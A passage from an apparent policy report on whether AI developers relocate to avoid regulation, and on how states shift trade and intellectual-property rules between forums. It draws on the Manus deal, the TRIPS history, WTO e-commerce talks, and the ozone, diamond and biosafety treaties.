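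If that was the aim, the move succeeded at first. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported.

The Chinese government then ordered the sale reversed. Its commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), and the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April, the country's economic planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, in a one-line statement quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). By then, Manus employees had joined Meta and earlier investors had received their money. Meta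 said the purchase had complied with the law.

In June, Manus's original investors were planning to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

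Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thinks Beijing was mainly warning its own technology leaders not to bypass national regulation (AWP Alliance News, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes the order as the first enforcement of a wider Chinese policy on technology leaving the country.

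China's leverage probably came more from the founders' presence in China than from any legal power over a Singaporean company. The EU could not do the same to an American developer. The case may also encourage avoidance that is harder to see. Gordon points out that Chinese founders may now set up their companies abroad from the start.

### Products kept out of the EU

Developers have often delayed or withheld products in the EU. This isn't regulatory arbitrage, because a developer that withholds a product gives up the market instead of serving it from a more lenient jurisdiction.

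| Product | Launch elsewhere | What happened in the EU | Law or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | Privacy law |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | Launched in July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | Wide American launch in April 2024 | Launched in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Launched in March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
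| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | The licence excluded EU residents and companies | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

None of these decisions was about a safety test, and most of the products arrived within a year. Italy's privacy regulator let ChatGPT return in exchange for changes, including an age check and a way for people to object to OpenAI training on their data. So the rule achieved some of its purpose, though Italy went without ChatGPT for a month.

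A company may also withhold a product to put pressure on a regulator. When Apple delayed AI features in the EU, it said the Digital Markets Act's requirement to work with rivals' products could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the delay as a sign that Apple knew the features would restrict competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, since only Apple knows what compliance would have cost.

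### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries and signed the EU's code of practice. Outsiders cannot tell whether Altman was bluffing or OpenAI stayed because it got weaker rules, since legislators were still writing the Act when he made the threat and OpenAI was lobbying to soften it.

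In its submission to Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, OpenAI asked for a broad text-and-data-mining exception. It offered an inducement more than a threat, arguing that Britain could become the AI capital of Europe by avoiding policy uncertainty. Britain has not adopted the exception. OpenAI still announced a British data-centre project, Stargate UK, in September 2025, but paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Copyright is unlikely to fully explain the pause, since the project was meant to run OpenAI's models for British customers, which does not require an exception for training.

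Other threats have had mixed results:

- **Meta in Europe.** From 2022 Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram if it could not send Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's regulator ordered it to stop the transfers in May 2023. Meta stayed, and a new agreement between the EU and the United States made the transfers lawful again that July.
- **OpenAI in California.** In August 2024 OpenAI argued that a state AI safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a narrower one in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.
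- **Meta in Canada.** Meta said it would block news on its platforms if Canada made it pay publishers. Canada passed the law, and Meta blocked the news in August 2023.

Meta carried out its threat to block news in Canada, probably because it earned little from news there and other countries were considering similar laws. A leading AI developer would lose much more by withdrawing a chatbot from the whole EU.

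### What decides where developers train

Most large AI computing is in the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues examined about 500 systems and found that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the systems' total computing power and China 15 per cent. Their data cover only a fraction of the world's capacity. This concentration can't be the result of developers moving to escape AI safety laws, because American companies already led the field before any country had such laws.

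No published study seems to have isolated the effect of AI law on where developers train their models. Research on related decisions suggests that electricity, land, capital and staff narrow the choice of site, and that law matters most when sites are otherwise similar. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American and Chinese companies came to the region for land, electricity and a foothold in its growing digital markets.

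Taxes and limits on construction can decide where companies build data centres. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90 per cent of the data-centre investment by companies receiving a sales tax exemption would not have come to the state without it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 because of their demand for electricity, and many operators built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so the pause was not the only reason, but the example shows that a company may not have to move far to reach different rules.

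Research staff are harder to move than computing. Thursby and Thursby surveyed more than 200 multinational companies in the mid-2000s about where they put their laboratories, and found that the quality of research staff, market potential, links with universities and protection of intellectual property all mattered. But AI researchers don't have to work near their chips, so a team in San Francisco can train a model in Texas or Johor without moving. A rule that applies only where the chips are is therefore much easier to avoid than one that applies to the company, its staff or its customers.

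### Evidence from polluting industries

Economists have tested a similar fear for decades, that strict environmental rules would drive factories to countries with lax ones, known as pollution havens. They have generally found a modest effect.

Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, regulation explained about 10 per cent of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010) found that the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent.

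Movement within a country can be larger than movement between countries. Greenstone (2002) estimated that American counties under stricter air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, relative to counties under looser rules. Some of those jobs probably moved to the counties with looser rules, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

Some industries also moved readily, which the averages don't show. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead by 90 per cent in 2008, exports of used car batteries to Mexico rose, and Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found more babies with low birth weight near Mexican recycling plants. Industries differ partly because most polluting ones are hard to move, given their transport costs and expensive plants. Regulation affects trade more in industries without these constraints (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005).

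AI training is only partly like these mobile industries. Developers can send data and model weights by cable at almost no cost, and can rent a data centre instead of building one. But few places have tens of thousands of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. The average effect for manufacturing could therefore understate the effect on a developer that can choose among several suitable data centres, and overstate it for one that has no alternative.

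### Exaggerated fear or missing test

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians exaggerate the cost of regulation because it suits them. The article mainly concerns the claim that a country must drop safety rules to win an AI race, but much of its reasoning also applies to relocation. Abiri disputes that regulation slows innovation, citing a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. He also argues that deregulation gives little lasting advantage because rivals catch up quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

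Companies warned that they would leave the EU and California but mostly stayed, which fits this argument fairly well. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is less convincing, since most investment in advanced AI has gone to the United States, where few binding safety rules applied. That doesn't show that regulation repels investors, but it hardly supports the idea that regulation attracts them.

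The opposing argument is that the absence of moves proves little. Most leading developers already work in the United States and have had little reason to leave. European and Californian rules also apply to developers wherever they train their models, so moving the training would not avoid them. Rules that might have driven companies out could have been weakened before they took effect, as the California bill was.

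A count of relocated companies also leaves out products that were withdrawn or never built. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, and legal and regulatory concerns were one of six categories of reasons. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit and halved the number of new ones.

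The Chinese case shows that leading developers will move training when a rule denies them something essential, but not whether they would move to avoid a safety review that cost a few million dollars or delayed a release by a month. To find out, researchers would need a country that hosts a lot of advanced training to adopt a costly rule covering only large training runs on its territory. They could then check whether those runs moved abroad more than smaller runs did, and more than the computing that serves finished models to customers.

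A fall in the country's share of the world's large training runs, say from 70 per cent before the rule to 40 per cent two years later, would be strong evidence of relocation if its shares of smaller runs and customer computing stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger still if the same developers were now carrying out the missing runs abroad. If all three shares fell together, higher electricity prices or a chip shortage would be a more likely cause. If none of them fell, even though the rule was expensive and easy to avoid by moving, the evidence would favour Abiri's side. Researchers would also have to check whether developers were avoiding the rule without leaving, by shrinking their runs to just below the threshold.

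## How states moved intellectual property and digital trade rules between forums

Governments can move a negotiation to a body or treaty that suits them better, which is known as forum shifting. Companies cannot do this, though they can move their AI training to another country. Governments have shifted forums on intellectual property for forty years and on digital trade more recently, but there are far fewer examples for AI safety.

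### From WIPO to the trade talks

In the early 1980s governments negotiated patents and copyright mainly at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency where each member has one vote. Developing countries imported most of their technology and wanted looser rules like those many already had at home. India's 1970 patent law protected a method of making a drug but not the drug itself, so an Indian company that found another method could sell the same medicine. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004) quotes a Western doctor who found Indian drugs selling in Nepal for a tenth to a twentieth of the British price.

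Pfizer, an American drug company, was losing sales to such competitors. Its executives took up an idea from a small group of policy advisers in Washington, which was to put intellectual property into GATT, where governments could enforce it through trade disputes. Drahos (2003), in *Expanding Intellectual Property's Empire*, describes how they got it onto the agenda:

1. In 1981 Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, became chairman of the committee through which American business advised the government on trade talks. The committee urged the government to use every lever it had, including aid and its votes on World Bank loans.
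2. The US trade representative supported the idea but found that the European Community, Japan and Canada did not. A new round of trade talks needed their agreement.
3. In March 1986, six months before ministers were due to meet, Pratt and the chairman of IBM formed a coalition of 13 large American companies. Their chief executives asked their counterparts in Europe and Japan to lobby their own governments.
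4. In September 1986 the ministers agreed to negotiate on intellectual property. Two years later, American, European and Japanese business groups published a joint draft.

More than a hundred governments signed the resulting agreement, TRIPS, in April 1994. Most had little to gain directly, since people and companies from developing countries had held only about 1 per cent of the world's patents in the 1970s. Drahos and Braithwaite conclude that American trade power overcame their resistance. Under a 1988 American law, the United States could count a country's resistance in multilateral talks towards a decision to investigate it and impose trade penalties, as GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue part two* explains.

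Developing countries probably had reasons besides coercion to accept TRIPS. GRAIN adds that they hoped a multilateral deal would limit such penalties, and the same talks offered them better access to markets for textiles and farm goods. They also had no good way to refuse, because the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, whose members had to accept TRIPS. A country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

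### Conditions for a successful shift

The law professor Laurence Helfer examined this move in "Regime Shifting" (2004) and pointed to three features that made trade talks more attractive than WIPO:

- **Leverage.** The United States and Europe could offer or refuse access to their markets, while at WIPO their votes counted no more than anyone else's.
- **Package deals.** A government could accept stricter patents in return for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs on shirts.
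- **Enforcement.** A country that broke its promises could face trade retaliation.

Braithwaite and Drahos had already described the strategy in *Global Business Regulation* (2000). A government can move a subject to another organisation, leave an organisation, or pursue the same aim in several at once. They found that only the most powerful states, above all the United States, could do this regularly, because it takes money, staff and the ability to make other states follow.

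Drahos argues that the United States and the EU kept the gains they made in new forums by coordinating their bilateral and multilateral demands and by making each treaty a minimum standard. Drahos compares this process to a ratchet because later treaties could add to the protection of intellectual property but not reduce it.

This explanation fits intellectual property well, but the move also required foreign support. The American plan stalled until European and Japanese companies supported it, which suggests that even the United States could not shift a subject into a multilateral forum alone.

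### Doha and the return to bilateral deals

Developing countries and allied charities and campaign groups responded by shifting forums themselves. Helfer found that they raised intellectual property in four areas where they had more influence: biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. In 1999, for example, the World Health Organization's members asked it to study how trade agreements affected access to medicines. The following year, a UN human rights body declared that TRIPS conflicted with human rights in some respects.

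None of these bodies could amend TRIPS, but their resolutions and reports gave developing countries arguments and expert support to use back at the WTO. The AIDS epidemic made the subject urgent. In April 2001, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. That autumn, after anthrax attacks in the United States, its government itself threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic.

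In November 2001 WTO ministers adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. It confirmed that governments may issue compulsory licences and decide for themselves when to do so. A compulsory licence lets someone make a patented product without the patent owner's consent. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) found 176 occasions between 2001 and 2016 when countries used or considered using the flexibilities in TRIPS to get medicines, and 100 of these involved compulsory licences or similar government use.

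By then the United States was seeking stricter terms in bilateral agreements. During the TRIPS talks there had been suggestions that it would ease its bilateral pressure if developing countries agreed to a deal, but according to Drahos it increased the pressure in the 1990s. Its 2000 trade agreement with Jordan required Jordan to apply most of a newer WIPO copyright treaty and to join a convention on plant varieties. Its 2003 agreement with Singapore limited the grounds for compulsory licences, less than two years after the Doha Declaration left the choice of grounds to each government.

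Judd (2010) calls the move to smaller agreements the second major forum shift in intellectual property, after the move from WIPO to the WTO. *Back to Bilateralism?* suggests that TRIPS may have been only a "pause" in a long American habit of bilateral bargaining. Because the TRIPS most-favoured-nation rule has no exception for later trade agreements, a country that promises American companies longer protection in one of these deals must usually give it to companies from every WTO member.

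Developing countries therefore kept part of what they won at Doha. Those without an American trade agreement could use the declaration in full, but those that wanted better access to the American market might have to give up some of it.

### Source code and data flows

Digital trade rules began in a small group of countries. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States and 11 other countries signed in 2016, barred governments from restricting most cross-border data flows, requiring companies to store data locally, or demanding the source code of mass-market software. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The other 11 countries brought the agreement into force as the CPTPP but suspended 22 provisions, many of which they had accepted to please the United States. About half of the 22 concerned intellectual property. The countries kept the clauses on source code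 and data flows, which suggests that several wanted them for their own reasons.

The United States put similar promises into USMCA and a 2019 agreement with Japan. It also proposed them at the WTO, where a group of members began talks on electronic commerce in 2019. According to Gao's *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*, China joined the talks at the last minute to shape the rules from the inside. The United States seemed to be repeating the intellectual property strategy of setting a standard in small agreements and then trying to spread it.

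The United States then withdrew support for its own proposals on data flows, data storage and source code at a meeting in Geneva on 25 October 2023. The American trade office, USTR (2023), explained that many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates. Kanth (2023) reported in *US drops proposals on data flows, source code, computing facilities* that China asked the American delegates for their reasons at the meeting and apparently got no answer.

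The decision divided American opinion. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* notes that Congress had approved these aims by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Saeed (2024), in *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't*, argues that trade agreements already contain policy space and the real motive was hostility to large technology companies. On the other side, Bot Populi, a website on digital rights and development, argued that a ban on demanding source code would threaten the accountability of AI systems. Saeed's point about policy space is fair for some agreements but not for CPTPP, whose source code ban has no exception for regulators.

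The United States also paused its digital trade talks with a group of Asian and Pacific countries. It did not take its proposals to another forum at the time, so the reversal was not a forum shift. The reversal did show that a state can stop ratcheting up treaty rules when its domestic politics change. The clauses in USMCA and the agreement with Japan stayed in force, since withdrawing a proposal does not cancel an earlier treaty.

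In July 2024, 82 of the 91 participants agreed on a text without the disputed clauses, according to Grieger (2024). The United States stayed out, partly because it thought the exception for national security was too weak. In *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, the National Board of Trade Sweden regretted the lack of rules on data and source code, which it considered essential for companies. Leaving out the source-code clause was useful for AI regulators, but the text requires a review within two years of entering into force, and WITA's *WTO Members Seal Plurilateral E-Commerce Deal* notes that the parties could then take up source code again.

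### The 2026 ministerial conference

Making the text part of WTO law requires consensus among the WTO's members, and India and others blocked it. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the text's supporters decided to go ahead through "interim arrangements" among themselves. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) puts their number at 67. The conference chair's summary, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), puts their share of world trade at about 70 per cent.

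The ministers also failed to renew a 1998 promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software, so it expired. The United States wanted to extend it for nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye insisted on two, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose 2026). The promise was not enforceable through WTO disputes, but without it, WTO rules no longer include a general commitment against charging duty on a downloaded AI model. Jose doubts that many countries will soon charge such duties, because they would be hard to collect.

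In May Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension, but members had still not renewed the promise when the WTO's General Council met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. There the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to receive countries' ratifications of the e-commerce agreement as its depositary. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the EU defended her right to do so. The United States also urged members to discuss WTO reform both inside and outside the organisation.

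The American trade representative, Greer (2026), wrote in *Another Fish Story From the WTO* that the "World Trade Organization isn't a serious forum" and that the United States would work regionally, bilaterally and, where necessary, unilaterally. The United States had already begun putting digital trade commitments into its bilateral tariff deals. Jose describes an analysis of deals with nine partners, which found that it was getting these commitments by threatening tariffs on other goods rather than by opening its own market in return.

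Helfer's conditions help explain why bilateral deals suited the United States better. In 1986 it had to persuade three major partners before the talks could start, and the creation of the WTO later let it include TRIPS in a package that other states could hardly refuse. In 2026 one objection was enough to block a decision, and the WTO's enforcement had weakened without a working court of appeal. In a bilateral deal, the United States could use access to its market as leverage over one partner at a time and enforce the result with its own tariffs.

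### Where governments discuss AI safety

Governments discuss AI in many bodies with overlapping members, and most of these bodies produce only voluntary commitments.

| Forum | Who takes part | Examples of its work on AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | In August 2025, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance | Not binding |
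| UN convention on certain conventional weapons | Its parties, deciding by consensus | Talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 | Guiding principles, not binding |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | A 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | AI principles of 2019, revised in 2024; collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code | Voluntary |
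| Council of Europe | 46 European countries, with others joining the negotiations | The Framework Convention of 2024 | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | The 2023 Bletchley Declaration on risks from advanced AI; safety commitments by companies in Seoul in 2024 | Voluntary |
| US–China talks | The two governments | A first official meeting on AI in May 2024; a shared statement that November that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Political |

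The major powers prefer different venues. China has favoured the UN and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Two months later an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

### Whether a state has moved an AI question to weaken it

TRIPS is an unusually well-documented case of moving rules between forums. Historians can identify a proposal that rich countries disliked at WIPO, the companies that suggested another forum, their letters and speeches arguing for it, and a treaty that gave them much of what they wanted. A comparable AI case would need a safety proposal in one body, a state that opposed it there, and signs that the same state took the subject elsewhere to get a weaker result. No AI safety question clearly meets this test, though several come close in some respects.

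Autonomous weapons are the clearest example of states moving an AI question between forums, but the states that moved it wanted stronger rules. A single country, such as Russia, can block a decision in the weapons convention, so Austria and others took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on these weapons, with Russia and India among those against. Opponents said the discussion belonged in the weapons convention. A state that wants weak rules may therefore do better by keeping a subject in a forum where it has a veto.

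Governments weakened the **Council of Europe**'s AI treaty without moving it to another forum. The United States, which is not a member but took part in the negotiations, wanted the treaty to leave out private companies unless a country chose to include them, according to press reports in early 2024. Britain, Canada and Japan reportedly supported this position. The final text lets each country either apply the treaty's duties to companies or address the risks by other means.

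The focus of the AI summits changed with the host. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. Safety was a smaller part of the French agenda than of the British one. But France also wanted to discuss investment and public benefits, and there is no good evidence that it took over the summit to weaken safety commitments.

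Bilateral trade talks are closest to the TRIPS pattern. The United States has used them to attack foreign digital rules it had failed to remove by other means, and Canada gave up its digital services tax. But the main US targets have been taxes and platform laws rather than AI rules. The source-code clauses are not a clear case of the pattern either, because negotiators wrote the earliest ones before governments were planning to audit AI.

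The absence of a proven case is not very reassuring, because few international bodies have proposed binding limits on advanced AI, and states that dislike such limits have had little reason to move the issue to another forum. Helfer also describes governments sending a difficult subject to a body that is unlikely to do anything important, to relieve the pressure for action. This would be very hard to detect in AI, where most of the bodies can only make recommendations and a government can always say that it chose one for its expertise.

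### Experiments and second chances

Having several forums also helps because one body can develop what another has tried. The G7 wrote its code of conduct in 2023, and the OECD later built a system for companies to report on how they follow it. In digital trade, Jose gives the example of African countries using a regional protocol to work out which digital products count as African and should so be exempt from customs duties, a question that WTO members had never settled.

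Weaker states can also use other forums to try again after losing in one. Developing countries could not stop TRIPS, but they got the Doha Declaration after building their case in health and human rights bodies. They took longer to win a rule requiring patent applicants to disclose where they obtained plants and other genetic material. They had wanted this since the 1990s, and the demand gained strength in biodiversity talks. In May 2024, members of WIPO, the organisation that rich countries had once left for GATT, adopted a treaty that requires disclosure.

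The legal scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs made the opposing case in 2007, arguing that scattering a subject across many bodies helps powerful states, which can choose among them or create new ones, while weaker states find it harder to form lasting alliances. A government with two or three AI specialists also cannot follow the UN, the summits, the standards bodies and its own trade talks at once. Even within the WTO, several smaller delegations complained in October 2026 that there were too many meetings on reform, according to Trade β Blog.

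Weaker states got second chances to negotiate intellectual property rules, and the medicines they obtained after the Doha Declaration were a real benefit. But to get those medicines, they needed a public emergency, years of work and outside groups with lawyers and doctors. The United States could reopen the bargain much more easily by offering one country at a time better access to its market.

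## How earlier safety agreements dealt with trade and investment law

If governments agree on binding limits for advanced AI, they will have to decide how those limits relate to the trade and investment treaties they have already signed. Governments faced the same problem in earlier agreements on ozone, diamonds, genetically modified crops and tobacco. Members of the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, while supporters of the diamond scheme asked the WTO for a waiver. Negotiators on modified crops could not agree and adopted a text that each side could interpret its own way. The tobacco treaty did not settle the question, and Australia had to defend its cigarette packaging law in three proceedings.

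### The ozone treaty's trade bans

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean electronics. A country outside the treaty could have attracted the factories that members were closing and sold CFCs back to them. To prevent this, Article 4 required members to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. Such restrictions are called non-party measures. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the talks on a plastics treaty, explains that these measures give outsiders a reason to join and stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing.

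UNEP's *Article 4* page gives the current text, which covers four kinds of trade:

- **The chemicals.** Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
- **Products containing them.** Members drew up a list that included refrigerators and car air conditioners, and those that did not object to it had to ban imports from non-parties.
- **Products made with them but not containing them.** Members had to decide whether a ban was feasible.
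- **Technology.** Members had to discourage exports of equipment for making or using the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies for exports that would help non-parties make them.

A non-party could escape the bans on chemicals and products by showing that it met the treaty's limits. This exemption made the bans more flexible than the original American shrimp ban, and so easier to defend under GATT's general exceptions. No government has challenged the ozone bans at GATT or the WTO, so their legality remains untested.

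The Protocol had 163 members by 1997 and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO. The best evidence that the trade bans helped comes from South Korea, which the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) examined. South Korea made 52 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992, although early estimates put the cost of replacing these chemicals far above the aid it could expect.

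The greatest threat to those exports was a possible ban on products made with CFCs. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs that left no detectable trace, so the ban would have been a process-based rule, which regulates how a product is made rather than what it contains. In 1993 the Montreal Protocol's technical panel advised that testing such products would cost far more than it was worth, and the members dropped the idea.

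Trade bans alone did not bring in most developing countries. The OECD found that very few apart from Mexico joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch. India and China had said they would join only if they got enough aid. Members set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and added $80 million to cover those two countries. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. After India and China joined, the countries still outside had few places left to buy or sell, which made the bans more effective.

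The OECD thought it impossible to separate the effects of the bans and the money. Brack concluded in a 1996 study that the trade provisions significantly helped the treaty attract members. South Korea's decision supports that view, but India and China are better evidence that payments persuaded countries to join.

The treaty also benefited from a concentrated industry. DuPont, a leading producer, announced in 1986 that it could sell substitutes for the main CFCs within five years if it had the right incentives. A few firms lead AI development too, so an agreement that covered their home countries would leave outsiders with few other suppliers. But unlike DuPont, a developer barred from training a model has no obvious substitute to sell. A ban on models trained without a safety review could also face the problem that defeated the rule on circuit boards, since tests of a finished model may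 not reveal how its developer trained it.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. In November 2002, governments launched the Kimberley Process with the diamond industry and campaign groups. Participating countries may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and each shipment needs a government certificate that the stones have not financed a rebel war.

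A participant that refuses diamonds from a WTO member outside the scheme appears to break GATT's most-favoured-nation rule and its ban on import prohibitions. Governments therefore went to the WTO, as the trade magazine JCK reported in 2003, and asked for a waiver, a decision that suspends a treaty duty for a particular purpose and period. Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement sets out the procedure:

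1. Governments send their request to the WTO council for goods, services or intellectual property, which has up to 90 days to consider it.
2. The General Council, which acts for ministers between their conferences, tries to reach consensus. If it fails, three quarters of the members can grant the waiver, which today means 125 of 166.
3. The decision must state the exceptional circumstances that justify the waiver, its conditions and the date it ends.
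4. Members review any waiver of more than a year annually.

In practice members almost always decide by consensus, so one determined objector can usually block a waiver. No member blocked this one, and the General Council approved it on 15 May 2003, effective from the start of that year. It applied to the 11 members that had asked for it and any others that later gave notice. By 2011 it covered the EU and 19 other members, according to the European Commission (2011). Members have renewed it several times, and a 2018 decision extended it to the end of 2024.

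Some lawyers thought the waiver was a mistake. Joost Pauwelyn argued in 2003 that WTO exceptions probably already covered the scheme, and that asking for permission implied that trade rules rank above human rights. According to the waiver's text, members granted it for legal certainty and did not prejudge whether an exception would have applied, which partly addresses this concern. This certainty seems worth the awkward implication for a government that wants to act quickly and avoid a lawsuit.

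Almost all countries that produce, process or trade diamonds now take part, according to the United Nations. In 2004 participants expelled the Republic of the Congo, which could not explain where its exports came from, and readmitted it three years later. The waiver protected the scheme from trade complaints but could not make it stricter. The scheme covers only diamonds that finance rebels, not abuses by governments or mining companies. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped start it, left in 2011 over such weaknesses. In 2019 governments again failed to agree on a wider scope, according to Mining Weekly's *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope* (2019).

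Governments could request a similar waiver for restrictions on AI models, including models that customers use as a service. The waiver would not protect them from claims under investment treaties or separate trade agreements. Certificates would also work less well for AI models than for diamonds. Customs officers can hold a parcel of diamonds until they have checked its papers, but someone could download a certified model, alter a copy and pass it on without going through customs or giving up the original.

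### The biosafety treaty and *EC–Biotech*

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, when the science on their risks is uncertain. Exporters including the United States, Canada and Argentina wanted the treaty to preserve their WTO rights. The EU and many developing countries feared that such a clause would cancel out the new right to refuse imports.

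The negotiators put both positions in the preamble. One paragraph says that the Protocol does not change a country's rights and duties under existing agreements. The next says that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". Both sides could claim success, but a judge would have no clear instruction on which agreement prevails in a conflict.

In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the EU had stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and that several member states had banned crops the EU had already approved. Brack, Falkner and Goll (2003) noted in *The next trade war?* that a WTO case normally took 12 to 18 months, including an appeal, but the panel stage of this case alone took three years.

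In September 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal, as ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* points out. The EU did not appeal. It had resumed approvals in 2004 and said the ruling would have no practical effect.

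The EU had asked the panel to interpret WTO law in the light of the Protocol. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention tells anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of relevant international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The WTO panel had to decide who "the parties" were, and it reasoned as follows:

1. The Vienna Convention defines a party as a state bound by a treaty, and it says "the parties to a dispute" elsewhere when it means only the states in a case.
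2. "The parties" to a WTO agreement are therefore all WTO members.
3. An outside treaty must bind all of them before a panel has a duty to consider it. Otherwise a country's WTO rights could change because of a treaty that it had chosen not to join.
4. Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and the United States had done neither. The panel therefore had no duty to consider the Protocol.

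The panel added that it could still choose to consult an outside treaty, as it might a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word. It looked at the provisions the EU had cited and found no need to rely on them.

Critics object that almost no treaty could pass this test. The WTO's members include Hong Kong and Taiwan, which cannot join most UN treaties in their own right. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission warned in 2006 that the panel's approach would increasingly cut WTO law off from the rest of international law as the WTO gained members. The group preferred to ask whether all the countries in the dispute had joined the outside treaty.

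The critics' test protects a country just as well from rules it has rejected, and it gives Article 31(3)(c) some practical use. It would not have helped the EU, however, because none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol. The panel expressly left open whether it could consider a treaty that bound everyone in a dispute but not every WTO member. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a post on a trade law blog, suggests that the panel was probably happy to avoid the related question of whether such a treaty could call into doubt the WTO's exclusive role in trade disputes. The Appellate Body discussed the meaning of "the parties" in a 2011 case about Airbus subsidies but did not settle it.

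This precedent is a particular problem for AI because the few leading firms are concentrated in the United States and China. If either country stayed out of an AI safety treaty and then challenged a member's ban on its models, the member could not rely on the treaty as law under either the panel's test or the critics'. Three large exporters of genetically modified crops did the same, staying out of the treaty and then suing. An ambiguous clause would matter less if the main exporters had joined, because they would be less likely to sue over restrictions they had accepted.

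### Plain packaging

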